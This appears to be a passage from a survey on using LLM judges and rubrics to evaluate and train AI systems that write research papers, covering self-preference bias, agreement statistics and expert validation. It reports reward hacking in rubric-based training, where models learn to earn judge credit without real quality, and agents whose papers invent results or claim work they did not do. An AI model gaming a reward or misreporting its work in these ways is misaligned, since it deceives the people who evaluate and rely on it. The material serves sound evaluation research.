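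Judges' bias toward their own answers had a modest effect on final scores, but one large enough to matter. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations graded with physicians' criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4.6 points out of 100 too high compared with a panel of five judges, after adjusting for how strictly it grades overall. The smallest Gemma model scored its own answers nearly 11 points too high.

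D'Souza and colleagues, by contrast, found no judge that favoured its own answers, because all four preferred Qwen's. This is weaker evidence, since a judge can rank Qwen first and still overrate its own answers, and the researchers had no independent record of which answers deserved higher scores.

Using several judges helps. On the code tests, a majority vote of five models from different families cut the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18 for GPT-5's work and from 1.78 to 1.29 for Sonnet's. On the writing instructions, where the ratios started lower, none of the reductions was statistically clear.

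### Errors that judges share

A majority vote works best when judges make different mistakes. If three judges are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 10.4% of the time. If they are always wrong about the same items, the majority is still wrong 20% of the time.

Real judges share some of their errors, but not all. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that every model's work had failed. The only correct verdict on these criteria is "fail", so if the judges agree more than chance predicts, they must share errors. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among five judges was 0.31 on the writing instructions and 0.15 on the code tests.

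Rao and Callison-Burch found much greater overlap on their classifiers' most confident mistakes. When one classifier, Jev, made such a mistake, 96% of the LLM judges' verdicts repeated its wrong answer.

Some of these answers may not be wrong. Among items rated by several people, most of Jev's confident mistakes were on those where the raters disagreed. The raters may also have followed conventions that the written criteria didn't include, such as how good an essay must be to earn the top level. Every judge that read only the criteria would then miss those conventions, a problem that a clearer rubric could fix but a larger panel could not.

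In the researchers' setups, taking the median score of a panel never significantly beat using the best single judge. A panel can still help against a bias that affects only one member, such as a judge's preference for its own writing, but it can't correct a bias that all the members share.

### Overlapping roles in PaperWrite-Bench

Miyai and colleagues used models from two families, and both families wrote papers and graded them.

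| Task | Model |
|---|---|
| Writing the research overviews | GPT-5 |
| Drafting the rubrics | GPT-5.4 |
| Scoring coverage | GPT-5.4 |
| Finding claims and flagging contradictions | GPT-5.4 |
| Rechecking the flagged contradictions | Sonnet 4.6 |
| Writing the papers | GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.6 |

In both rankings, the top system came from a different model family than the judge, which is reassuring at first sight. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 came first on coverage, which GPT-5.4 scored. Codex with GPT-5.4 had the fewest contradictions, and Sonnet 4.6 made the final decision on those.

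Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 beat Codex with GPT-5.4 by 0.27 points on coverage. This is quite strong evidence, because the true lead is larger if GPT-5.4 favours its own writing when grading, or if its rubrics favour the points that a GPT model would choose to include. A general preference for AI prose over human prose wouldn't affect the result, since AI systems wrote all the papers compared.

GPT-5.4 may still be unusually hard on its own writing. On HealthBench, the two Llama judges were stricter with their own answers than with other models' answers. Neither of the GPT judges in that study was, but GPT-5.4 wasn't tested.

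Other coverage comparisons favoured the judge's model family. Codex with GPT-5.4 scored 0.10 points higher than Claude Code with the older Sonnet 4. A bonus like the one GPT-5 gave itself on HealthBench would be worth about 0.18 points on this scale, so removing it would reverse their order. Such a bonus would not fully explain Codex's improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which was 0.33 points.

The contradiction ranking may be biased towards Codex, because GPT-5.4 did the first check and the ranking favoured its model family. Sonnet 4.6 rechecked only the claims that GPT-5.4 had flagged, so if GPT-5.4 overlooked errors in its own papers, Codex's total of 3.0 is too low. Leniency by Sonnet 4.6 can't explain Codex's lead, because the ranking went against Sonnet's own family.

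Favouritism would have to be severe to explain the whole gap. For the true error totals to be equal, GPT-5.4 would have to miss, for example, 77% of its own errors and only 20% of Claude Code's, a self-preference ratio of nearly 4. GPT-5's ratio was about 1.5 on the writing instructions and HealthBench but 20 on code, so a ratio of 4 isn't impossible.

Codex's results with GPT-5 make this explanation less likely. GPT-5.4 found an average of 10.2 contradictions in those papers, almost as many as in Claude Code's. If it favoured the whole GPT family, it should have missed many of those errors too. To explain the gap, GPT-5.4 would have to miss many errors in its own writing but few in GPT-5's, whereas GPT-5 strongly favoured both itself and its relative on the code tests.

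Rerunning the first stage with a different model would directly test whether GPT-5.4 favoured its own papers. Gemini would be a good choice because it wrote none of the papers. If Gemini also found about three major contradictions per paper for Codex with GPT-5.4 and about ten for Claude Code, favouritism could not be the reason for the gap. Repeating the check with GPT-5.4 would show only how much its results vary from run to run.

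## Agreement between rubric scores and expert judgement

Swapping one LLM judge for another can expose a bias, but two judges can agree and both be wrong. Researchers therefore check a judge's scores by having experts grade some of the same texts and measuring how well the verdicts match. The result depends heavily on the statistic they choose.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose an expert and an LLM judge each check a reconstruction of the bridge paper for the same 100 elements. Each marks 90 elements as present:

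| | Expert: present | Expert: absent |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 85 | 5 |
| Judge: absent | 5 | 5 |

Raw agreement is the share of elements with matching verdicts, here 85 + 5 out of 100, or 90%. Despite this high agreement, the judge noticed only five of the ten omissions that the expert found.

Raw agreement flatters the judge because most of the elements are present. If both graders had marked 90% of the elements as present at random, they would both have said "present" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of them and "absent" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%. They would therefore have agreed 82% of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

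- kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In this case kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

F1 combines precision and recall for one kind of verdict:

- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

For "present", precision is the fraction of the judge's "present" verdicts that the expert agrees with, and recall is the fraction of the expert's "present" verdicts that the judge agrees with. Both are 85 ÷ 90, so F1 is 0.94. For "absent", F1 is 0.50. A judge that marked all 100 elements as present without reading anything would get an F1 of 0.95 for "present" and a kappa of 0. An F1 score therefore means little unless the researchers say which verdict it describes or average it over both.

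*ARE-bench* (2026) has AI agents continue half-finished research projects and grades them with checklists. Its seven agents passed between 80% and 93% of the items on average, so a judge that passed every item would look fairly accurate.

Correcting for chance agreement can reverse a comparison. In *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of AI systems in language teaching, the best judge matched human verdicts 91.1% of the time, with a kappa of 0.746. When Huang and colleagues had two people grade research plans for Idea2Plan, the two agreed 88.4% of the time, but their kappa was higher, at 0.768. Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 65% for L2-Bench and 50% for Idea2Plan.

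Kappa also depends on the share of elements that are present in the texts. A judge that is right 90% of the time about both present and absent elements has a kappa of 0.80 if half the elements are present, but only 0.59 if 90% are. Printing the full table of verdicts, as above, avoids this problem.

Ordinary kappa is too strict for a five-level scale like the one in PaperWrite-Bench because it treats a 4 instead of a 5 as a complete miss. Quadratic-weighted kappa penalises each error by the square of its size, so a four-level error counts 16 times as much as a one-level error. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the judge matched the experts' score exactly only 66.7% of the time on a five-level scale, but the weighted kappa was 0.84 because most misses were small.

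Kendall's tau-b compares rankings instead of individual verdicts:

- tau-b = (C − D) ÷ √((N − T₁) × (N − T₂))

Here N is the number of pairs, C is the number that both graders rank the same way, and D is the number they rank in opposite ways. T₁ and T₂ are the numbers of pairs each grader ties. For example, if the expert and rubric rankings agree on seven of ten pairs of papers and disagree on two, and only the expert ties the last pair, tau-b is (7 − 2) ÷ √(9 × 10), or 0.53. Tau-b ranges from −1 for opposite rankings to 1 for identical ones.

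### The 72 pairs behind PaperWrite-Bench

Miyai and colleagues tested whether coverage scores match human preferences. They used reconstructions of 12 source papers by four agent configurations (Claude Code and Codex, each with an older and a newer model), which gave six pairs per paper and 72 in total. Three people with experience reviewing for leading conferences judged 24 pairs each, choosing a winner or a tie. The correlation (tau-b) between their choices and the rubric's rankings was 0.578.

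If there were no ties, that would mean the paper the reviewer preferred also had the higher rubric score in about 79% of pairs. This is clearly better than guessing and good evidence that coverage scores measure something reviewers care about.

But three reviewers with 24 pairs each account for exactly 72, so each pair seems to have had only one reviewer. The 79% is hard to interpret without knowing how often two reviewers would have disagreed. If each reviewer had an independent 79% chance of picking the better paper, two reviewers would agree on 67% of pairs, and even a perfect rubric would match a single reviewer only 79% of the time. If two reviewers would agree on 95% of pairs, a perfect rubric would match each of them about 97% of the time, and most of the mismatches would come from errors in the rubric.

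A second reviewer would also help explain the mismatches that Miyai and colleagues attribute to a bias towards conciseness. If two people independently preferred the same concise paper, it would be more natural to conclude that the rubric undervalues conciseness.

The effective sample is also smaller than the number of pairs, because each source paper's six pairs reuse the same four reconstructions. One unusually good or bad reconstruction therefore affects three pairs. Some comparisons are much easier than others. On the full benchmark, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.60 points higher than Codex with GPT-5, but Codex with GPT-5.4 scored only 0.10 points higher than Claude Code with Sonnet 4. A single correlation over all the pairs doesn't show whether the rubric can separate papers of similar quality. Reporting agreement separately for the close pairs would show this, but only roughly,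 because there are only 12 pairs for each combination of agents.

The test also covers only the overall ranking. The reviewers didn't score individual elements, so a judge could get many of them wrong and still pick the better paper. The manual check found that 96% of flagged contradictions were genuine, but it validates a different measure.

### How often experts agree with each other

*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) had 50 people with computing or AI expertise compare ten pairs of AI-written research reports, with five people judging each pair. Two experts judging the same pair agreed only 58% of the time, while GPT-5.5 agreed with an individual expert 68% of the time.

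A good judge should agree with inconsistent experts more often than the experts agree with each other. If each expert independently picks the better report 70% of the time, two experts agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of pairs, while a perfect judge would match each expert on 70%. GPT-5.5's 68% is close to the best possible score under this simple model, although with only ten pairs its true agreement rate could be anywhere from 54% to 80%.

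Two other benchmarks report kappas for both kinds of agreement. *DeepSurvey* (2026) compares judges of AI-written literature surveys, and *MA-Bench* (2026) tests language models on operational planning.

| Benchmark | Judge and experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|
| *The Alien Space of Science* | 68% | 58% |
| *DeepSurvey* | kappa 0.65 | kappa 0.70 |
| *MA-Bench* | kappa 0.54 | kappa 0.43 |
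| *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (validity checks) | kappa 0.82 | kappa 0.82 to 0.91 |

*MA-Bench* describes the 0.43 agreement between individual experts as the ceiling for a judge, but its own judge scored higher. The judge was compared with the whole panel, whose verdicts should be more reliable than any one member's, so that figure is a useful reference point but not a hard limit.

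The last row is the most encouraging for reconstruction. Its validity score consists of specific rubric checks, on which both the judge and the experts were much more consistent than people choosing the better of two reports. Checking whether a text mentions six volunteers should leave less room for opinion than judging whether it is a good paper.

### JudgeEval and later judges

To test judges directly against human grading, Starace and colleagues built the JudgeEval dataset for PaperBench. They collected partial replications of five papers, some written from scratch and others adapted from the original authors' code. They graded every bottom-level requirement by hand and treated those grades as correct.

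On this dataset, o3-mini, the chosen judge, had an F1 score of 0.83, and o1 had 0.84. GPT-4o had 0.73, GPT-4o mini had 0.59, and random guessing had 0.49. Accuracy, precision and recall for o3-mini were also 0.83, which corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.66.

Some of the remaining disagreement may come from human error, since there is no figure for how often two people would give the same verdict on these replications. Starace and colleagues say the judge is less accurate than an expert. Five papers are also a small sample, even with many requirements per paper, because a judge that misreads one repository may get many related requirements wrong.

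These judges date from early 2025, and later models have scored higher on similar tests. Huang and colleagues randomly chose one generated plan for each of 30 papers. Two people graded every yes-or-no question, and a third settled the disagreements. GPT-5 had an F1 of 0.937 against the final human grades. In *L2-Bench*, DeepSeek V3.2 reached 0.942 on 48 teaching tasks.

The figures of 0.83 and 0.94 come from different tests, so the difference between them should not be read as an improvement. A research plan is a short text, whereas a PaperBench judge has to find the relevant files in a repository and work out what the code does. Checking a reconstructed section is more like grading a plan, so the later figures are probably the better guide to how well GPT-5.4 could do on PaperWrite-Bench. Every judge that Huang and colleagues tested passed too many items, so coverage scores may also be slightly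 too high.

### Ranking systems and grading single texts

A judge can rank systems well and still be unreliable on individual texts. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (Hwang, Naik and colleagues, 2026) tests this on ScholarQA-CS2, the part of AstaBench in which AI systems answer computer-science questions with long, cited reports. Each report's score is the average of four measures: how much of a rubric the report covers, how relevant its paragraphs are, and two measures of whether its citations support its claims.

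Experts read three reports on each of 200 questions and ranked them, with ties allowed. This gave 600 pairs, each judged by two experts. To measure agreement at the system level, the researchers averaged the scores for each of the six systems and compared the benchmark's ranking of the systems with the experts' ranking. At the instance level, they compared the benchmark's ranking of each pair of reports with the expert's.

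The tau-b was 0.40 at the system level but only 0.25 at the instance level. When the researchers kept only the pairs on which both experts agreed, these rose to 0.60 and 0.36. On those pairs, leaving out one system, Elicit, raised the system-level figure to 1.00, a perfect match. This result needs some caution because the researchers removed Elicit after noticing that it caused many of the disagreements, and ranking the five remaining systems involves only ten comparisons. They suspect that their reformatting made experts like Elicit's reports less.

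Rankings of systems are more reliable than scores on single papers because random errors partly cancel in an average. Suppose one agent's papers are truly 0.3 points better than another's on average, and the measured gap on a single source paper varies around that with a standard deviation of 0.6 points. The better agent will score higher on a given source paper about 69% of the time, but its average over 51 source papers will almost certainly be higher.

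This supports PaperWrite-Bench's ranking of agents more than its score for any one paper. For example, the 0.28-point gap between the two PINO reconstructions is weak evidence that an expert would find Claude Code's more complete.

On individual pairs, the experts agreed with each other 55.0% of the time and with the benchmark 51.6% of the time. Both figures are low partly because there were three possible verdicts and several systems were of similar quality. When the researchers limited the comparison to one strong, one middling and one weak system, agreement rose substantially. A study can therefore report high agreement because it compared systems that were easy to tell apart. Replacing the judge with other Gemini, Claude and GPT models made little difference to the overall results.

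Hwang and colleagues also found that the question put to the experts matters a great deal. In a smaller study, experts gave an overall preference and also rated each report on whether it covered everything they expected. Agreement with the benchmark's rubric-coverage score was:

| Experts and questions | With overall preference | With experts' coverage ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions near their field (60 pairs) | 25.0% | 58.3% |
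| Their own questions on topics they knew closely (75 pairs) | 25.3% | 60.0% |

Experts' overall preferences were almost useless for checking the coverage score, because experts also cared about citations, relevance and style, and each weighted these differently. Zhang and colleagues also conclude in their survey that agreement with experts validates a score only as a measure of the property the experts judged. Miyai and colleagues could make their validation more useful by asking reviewers which reconstruction covers more of the source paper and, separately, which one they prefer.

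The judge agreed less with experts who knew more about the topic. Averaged over all four measures, agreement was 66.7% with experts working near their field and 58.7% with experts who had written the questions themselves. Hwang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are better at imitating a general researcher than a specialist. The samples are small and the questions differed, but the result suggests that a reconstruction judge might agree less with a source paper's own authors than with ordinary reviewers.

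### Rubrics without a source paper

*Into the Unknown* asks scientists to state in advance what a good paper would have to achieve, because a rubric can't be based on a published paper when nobody has done the research yet. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US national laboratories, set 15 open problems based on their own papers in quantum computing, plasma physics, chemistry, materials science and related fields. Each problem is a follow-up study that, as far as the scientist knows, nobody has published.

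The scientists first described each direction in two or three sentences and listed their criteria. Claude Opus 5 turned these notes into a detailed task description and two rubrics, which the scientists then corrected line by line, making 112 edits in total. For the problem of finding a better way to choose measurements in automated experiments, the draft required an improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions. The edited version requires a large speedup on at least four of the five, with the new method needing at most half the measurements. In another rubric, the scientist replaced the name of a software setting with the physical condition it stood for, that an isolated atom has zero energy.

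These rubrics check three things:

- Integrity: the paper matches its code and logs, and contains no invented or untraceable results.
- Completeness: the agent has submitted everything the task requires, such as training logs and a plan written before the experiments.
- Sufficiency: the research meets the scientist's conditions for success.

In reconstruction, the judge grades against the source paper. Here, the judge assesses integrity from the agent's own record of its work, and success against a list of conditions that many different papers could meet. The agent also sees all the conditions beforehand, whereas a reconstruction agent never sees its rubric. This difference is reasonable because an agent can copy facts from a rubric into a paper but can't obtain a scientific result just by reading that it needs one.

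Nine AI agents, considered the best available in August 2026, each attempted all 15 problems. They had the original paper, its code and data, internet access and no time limit, and could return to an unfinished submission up to five times. Each of the 135 papers took about 14 hours to produce and 28 minutes to grade.

None of the papers met every condition, and 114 failed the integrity check. The most common integrity failures were a mismatch between paper and code (90 papers), numbers that contradicted the evidence (85) and claims of work the agent had not done (68). Only three agents wrote papers that passed the integrity check: GPT-6 Astra with 11, GPT-5.6 Sol with 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 with 4.

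The zero is partly due to strict grading, since a single failed item fails the paper. GPT-6 Astra passed 97.8% of the integrity items and 83.6% of the items specific to each problem. Inadequate files or records affected 128 of the 135 papers, and some of those faults have little to do with the quality of the science. But even if the pass mark were lowered to 90% of the items, GPT-6 Astra would meet the scientists' conditions for success on only 27% of its papers, and no other agent would exceed 20%. On the stricter measure, 83 papers missed the scientific targets themselves.

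GPT-6 Astra was also the judge, which makes its first place somewhat suspect. *Beyond fabrication* reports a partial check in which a model from another company regraded 30 of the papers with the same prompt and rubrics. With the agents grouped by company, both judges produced the same ranking, but the second judge passed 12 papers on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed 6. The ranking by company therefore looks more reliable than the exact number of integrity failures.

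### Consistent verdicts and scientists' criticisms

*Into the Unknown* tested consistency by having two judges each grade the same 52 papers four times. The figures show how often all four runs agreed.

| Verdict | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Individual integrity items | 87.6% | 92.7% |
| Individual problem-specific items | 89.7% | 94.9% |
| Whether the paper passes integrity | 86.5% | 69.2% |
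| Whether it passes integrity and completeness | 100.0% | 78.8% |
| Overall grade | 86.5% | 57.7% |

Claude Opus 5.5 was more consistent than GPT-6 Astra on single items but less consistent on whole papers. Under strict grading, a changed verdict on one item changes the paper's result only if the paper passes every other item. Opus 5.5's changes occurred more often in such papers, while GPT-6 Astra's occurred more often in papers that failed other items anyway. Coverage averages depend much less on where the changes occur.

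GPT-6 Astra's 100% is another case where raw agreement overstates a judge's reliability. It never passed any of these papers on both integrity and completeness, so its four verdicts always matched. A program that rejected every paper would also score 100%. The team chose GPT-6 Astra as the official judge and takes the majority of its four verdicts, counting a two-two split as a failure.

The researchers asked the scientists who wrote the original papers to assess three anonymous AI-written follow-ups each. The scientists said whether each follow-up had achieved its goal, what its major weaknesses were, and whether it came near the quality or impact of their own paper. The researchers split these answers into separate points, then checked whether any rubric item addressed each point and, if so, whether the judge's verdict matched the scientist's.

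| Question | Points raised | Addressed by the rubric | Verdict matches, if addressed | Addressed and matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did it achieve its goal? | 41 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| What are its major weaknesses? | 133 | 94% | 83% | 78% |
| Is its quality or impact near the original's? | 73 | 75% | 64% | 48% |

Averaging by paper instead of by point gives matches of 100%, 80% and 69%. The 69% has an uncertainty range of 54% to 83% and leaves out the points that no rubric item addressed. With those points included, the automated grading reproduced only 35 of the scientists' 73 points about quality and impact.

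The perfect result on the first question is impressive because the scientists approved the rubrics before seeing any of the papers. It shows that rubric grading can match how a scientist would apply their own conditions, though another expert in the field might have set different ones.

These percentages also measure only whether the judge catches weaknesses, not whether it is too harsh. Every answer to the question about weaknesses is a complaint, so a judge that failed every item would match all the complaints that the rubric addressed. To test for harshness, the researchers would also need scientists to mark what each paper did well. They could then calculate a kappa from both kinds of verdict.

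Many of the missed points concern the quality of an argument. One scientist objected that a follow-up paper summarised earlier research without explaining how it motivated the new method. The judge gave the paper full credit on both rubric items covering this subject, citing its many comparisons with other methods. The scientist didn't dispute that the comparisons were there. A Related Work section in PaperWrite-Bench could similarly get full coverage by naming every line of research on the list without connecting any of them to the paper's own idea.

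## Training and tuning systems on rubric scores

A rubric that gives full credit to a disconnected Related Work section does limited harm when developers use it only to evaluate finished systems. If they train a model on the same scores, the model will learn to write more sections like that.

### How a rubric becomes a reward

Training on a rubric is a form of reinforcement learning. The model writes several versions of a text from one prompt, and an LLM judge scores each version on every rubric element. Software combines those scores into a single number, the reward, and adjusts the model to make versions with higher rewards more likely. This repeats with new prompts, often for hundreds of steps.

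The usual reward is the same weighted average that evaluators use for grading.

A common training algorithm, GRPO, then compares each version with the others from the same prompt:

- advantage = (reward − group's average reward) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose a model writes four versions of the Experiment section in the bridge paper, with rewards of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6. The average is 0.4 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and 1.4. GRPO makes the last version more likely and the first less likely. An element affects this comparison only if the versions differ on it. If all four leave out the weakness on wet concrete, they lose the same amount of reward, so the advantages don't change and the model doesn't learn to include it.

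With a rubric-based reward, developers can see which elements a text failed and correct any rubric element that is wrong, which they can't do with a bare score of 6 out of 10. Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues, in *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, also argue that weighted criteria give partial credit, so a text can earn something for improving in one respect. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 28% on HealthBench over training on simple overall ratings.

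### How training magnifies small flaws

A rare mistake by the judge barely changes an average score, but training can make it common. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts contain a vague phrase that the judge wrongly accepts as a comparison with the older detector. If each training step raises the odds of that phrase by 10%, the phrase will appear in 86% of drafts after 50 steps.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small Qwen model on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 unanimously rejected.

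| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 83%, 76% | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

At the start of training, GPT-4o mini, the judge, agreed with the panel on 83% of the medical criteria, which would look tolerable in a benchmark. By the end, about two thirds of the new credits it gave were wrong. The model trained with this judge peaked on HealthBench at step 200 and by step 450 had lost a quarter of its improvement, while its training reward was still rising.

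The judge wrongly gave credit in three ways, about equally often. It accepted text that met only part of a multi-part criterion, inferred a claim that the text never made, or accepted a related claim in place of the right one. The stronger judge made the same kinds of mistake about a seventh as often. Many elements in PaperWrite-Bench combine several facts, so a model trained on them could learn to supply the easiest fact and leave out the rest.

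Averaging rubric scores can also be exploited, because points for minor elements can make up for a missing central one. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains that a model in training can learn to earn the easy points instead of meeting the critical criterion.

A better judge can't fix a rubric that leaves things out. In one test, a model was trained on medical questions with GPT-OSS-120B. When the panel judged with the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without the rubric, the same panel preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 1.10 for relevance and 0.85 for factual correctness.

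The likely explanation, according to Mahmoud and colleagues, is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted material. The evidence is correlational, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. The explanation is still plausible because listing what an answer should include is much easier than listing every way it could go wrong.

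Coverage rubrics for reconstruction are even more one-sided, because almost every element tests for the presence of something. Subtracting points for each contradiction would help, but it wouldn't discourage invented details that are graded as neutral.

### Training a model to plan research

Rubric training can work well if developers watch for these problems. In the Meta study *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained models to write research plans. Llama 4 Maverick read published papers and extracted up to three research goals from each, with 15 rubric items and a reference plan for each goal. Claude Sonnet 4 then cut each rubric to ten items and kept the best goal per paper. This produced 6,872 training goals in machine learning, and the researchers built further sets from medical papers and preprints.

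The collection is ResearchPlanGen, where Wang and colleagues found that about a third of the criteria followed directly from the question. Some of that overlap is reasonable because a plan should meet the requirements stated in its goal. In the example that Goel and colleagues print, half the items check such requirements.

A frozen copy of the main model, Qwen3-30B, graded the plans using the rubric and the reference plan, which the model writing the plans did not have. Checking a plan against a rubric is easier than writing the plan, so a model can usefully grade plans it couldn't have written. An item counted as satisfied only if the relevant part of the plan also broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and cost-efficient. The reward was the share of satisfied items, minus 1 if the plan exceeded 750 words or lacked the required format. Goel and colleagues added the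 length limit because plans had grown much longer in early trials.

Both parts of the rubric mattered. In tests on a smaller model, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the share of satisfied items was:

| Training | Items satisfied |
|---|---|
| None | 12.0% |
| Imitating the reference plans | 3.4% |
| Full rubric reward | 29.7% |
| Without the paper-specific items | 20.9% |
| Without the general guidelines | 19.8% |

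The model trained to imitate the reference plans learned their style, including the same first word, but began to miss explicit requirements. This is a good argument for training with rubrics rather than training a model to copy published work, although the reference plans were themselves vague and satisfied only 24.1% of the rubric items.

Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared the main model's plans for 100 goals from before and after training. Three experts judged each goal, at 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours. They preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the earlier plan for 2. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10 after training. The experts also rated 84% of the rubric items as at least necessary for a good plan.

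The trained model's plans won 77.1% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements, but only 43.7% on clarity about how to carry them out and 36.4% on feasibility. Training had made the plans more thorough and more complicated.

There were already signs of this in the automated scores. The frozen grader's scores rose throughout training, but after about step 120, Claude Sonnet 4's scores for the same plans lagged behind. Claude's scores for cost-efficiency fell while the frozen grader's rose. Later plans also contained superfluous details that may have inflated the frozen grader's scores. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. Claude's scores could reveal the problem because Claude was a stronger model, and a company training its own best model might not have a stronger grader available.

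Even the majority verdict of a panel of leading models agreed only weakly with the experts' consensus on individual plans (kappa = 0.297). The result is convincing because of the human study.

### Meta's rubrics against slop

"Slop" commonly means AI-generated text that looks finished but has little substance. In September 2026, Meta published a method for training models not to produce it. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) reports that Jason Weston, one of the researchers, wrote on X, "Claim: we've solved the AI slop problem (!)". The full account followed in October.

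In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) first tested existing judges. They removed one section from a good computer-science paper, such as the introduction or conclusion, and had Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 write a replacement of similar length. The same two models chose between the replacement and the original, seeing each pair in both orders. They preferred the AI version in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons, depending on which model wrote and which judged. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for each missing section, the AI version scored higher every time.

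Those rubrics were long checklists of the paper's claims, methods and results. A section scored higher if it summarised the whole paper, and the human authors lost points for omitting details they had deliberately put elsewhere.

The 100% result doesn't apply directly to reconstruction, because GPT-5.6 wrote its rubrics without seeing the missing section. The rubrics in PaperWrite-Bench come from the original text, so the original should score close to full marks. But reconstruction scoring shares the fault behind the 100% result, which is that a coverage score never penalises a section for including too much. Only the page limit keeps an agent from adding more.

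To build better rubrics, Li and colleagues assumed that expert writing should score higher than a model's and searched for a rubric-generating prompt that produced this result. They tried an initial prompt on sections from eight papers, holding out five more papers for testing. A second model, Kimi-K2.6, then read the scores and failures and rewrote the prompt to widen the gap in the humans' favour, based on real quality and not "superficial tells". They repeated this process seven times. On the held-out papers, the human sections' average score rose from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of Meta's own model, Muse Spark 1.1, fell from 7.6 to 2.7. The new rubrics rewarded selection, economy and keeping to the section's purpose.

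By itself, this shows only that one can find a rubric on which humans score higher. A rubric that rewarded some harmless habit of human authors would pass the same test. The size of the humans' lead over GPT-5.6 is better evidence. It was 1.39 points for high-quality papers, 0.95 for medium ones and 0.37 for weak ones, so the rubrics seem to measure something besides who wrote the text.

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B on 2,244 sections from 561 papers. After the first round, they built a second set of rubrics to target the trained model's remaining faults, and trained on both sets. They kept a third set for testing only. GPT-5.6 judged the final scores, which are scaled so that the human originals get 10:

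| Writer | First set | Second set | Third set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B, untrained | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After one round | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After two rounds | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 9.4 | 11.2 | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 8.5 | 11.5 | 9.4 |

The second row is the clearest example of a model fitting its rubric. One round of training raised Qwen's score above the human authors' on the first set of rubrics, which it was trained on. Testing on that set alone would have missed that its score fell by 3.4 points on the second set and did not change on the third.

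Qwen's score on the third set rose from 8.4 to 9.6 after the second round. That is an achievement for a fairly small model, especially as Li and colleagues designed the set to expose its weaknesses. They rank Qwen first by comparing each model's lowest score, but its lead over Opus 5.5 comes from the first set, which Qwen had trained on, and the two are level on the third.

Results in other kinds of writing varied. With one round of training, Qwen's score for continuing stories rose from 2.8 to 8.2, ahead of every other model tested. For Wikipedia sections, it rose only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 8.9. The stories also changed in a way the rubric score didn't reflect. Their average sentence length rose from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 for the human authors. Adding a reward calculated directly from features such as sentence length reduced the average to 20, and the rubric score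 stayed at 8.2.

### What 38 judgements can establish

The human evidence for Meta's method consists of 38 blind comparisons. The researchers preferred the trained model to the untrained one 16 times to 2 on sections of their own papers, and 19 times to 1 on stories. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because if they had no real preference, the trained model would win by at least 16 to 2 less than once in a thousand tries. If the comparisons were independent, the true preference rates are probably between 65% and 99% for papers and between 75% and almost 100% for stories.

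But the comparisons show only that these readers prefer the trained model to the untrained one. No reader compared it with Opus 5.5 or with the human originals, so no human evidence supports the claim to have solved slop. The readers had also designed the method and knew which faults it was meant to remove. Even without labels, they could have recognised the untrained model because it tended to squeeze the whole paper into one section.

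Smaller differences need far more data. Detecting a true preference of 60% with reasonable reliability takes about 200 independent judgements. More detailed judgements would also help. In *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025), expert writers marked the passages that bothered them, which shows what is wrong as well as which text is preferred.

### Measuring connections instead of content

A rubric isn't the only way to look for weak scientific writing. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Science or Slop?*, measure whether the parts of a paper connect, without a source paper or a list of expected content. Each of their six measures is the share of items with a particular fault:

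- Cross-references: sections, figures and tables that no other section mentions.
- Redundancy: sentences that mostly repeat earlier sections.
- Arguments: key claims in the Introduction with nothing leading up to them.
- Citations: works cited without being grouped, compared or related to others.
- Figures: content in a method diagram that isn't needed to show the method.
- Examples: papers with results tables but no concrete input, output or case.

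The citation measure could catch the disconnected Related Work section that a coverage rubric would pass. But a paper could score perfectly on all six measures and still report the wrong accuracy for the bridge program, so they can only supplement a comparison with the source.

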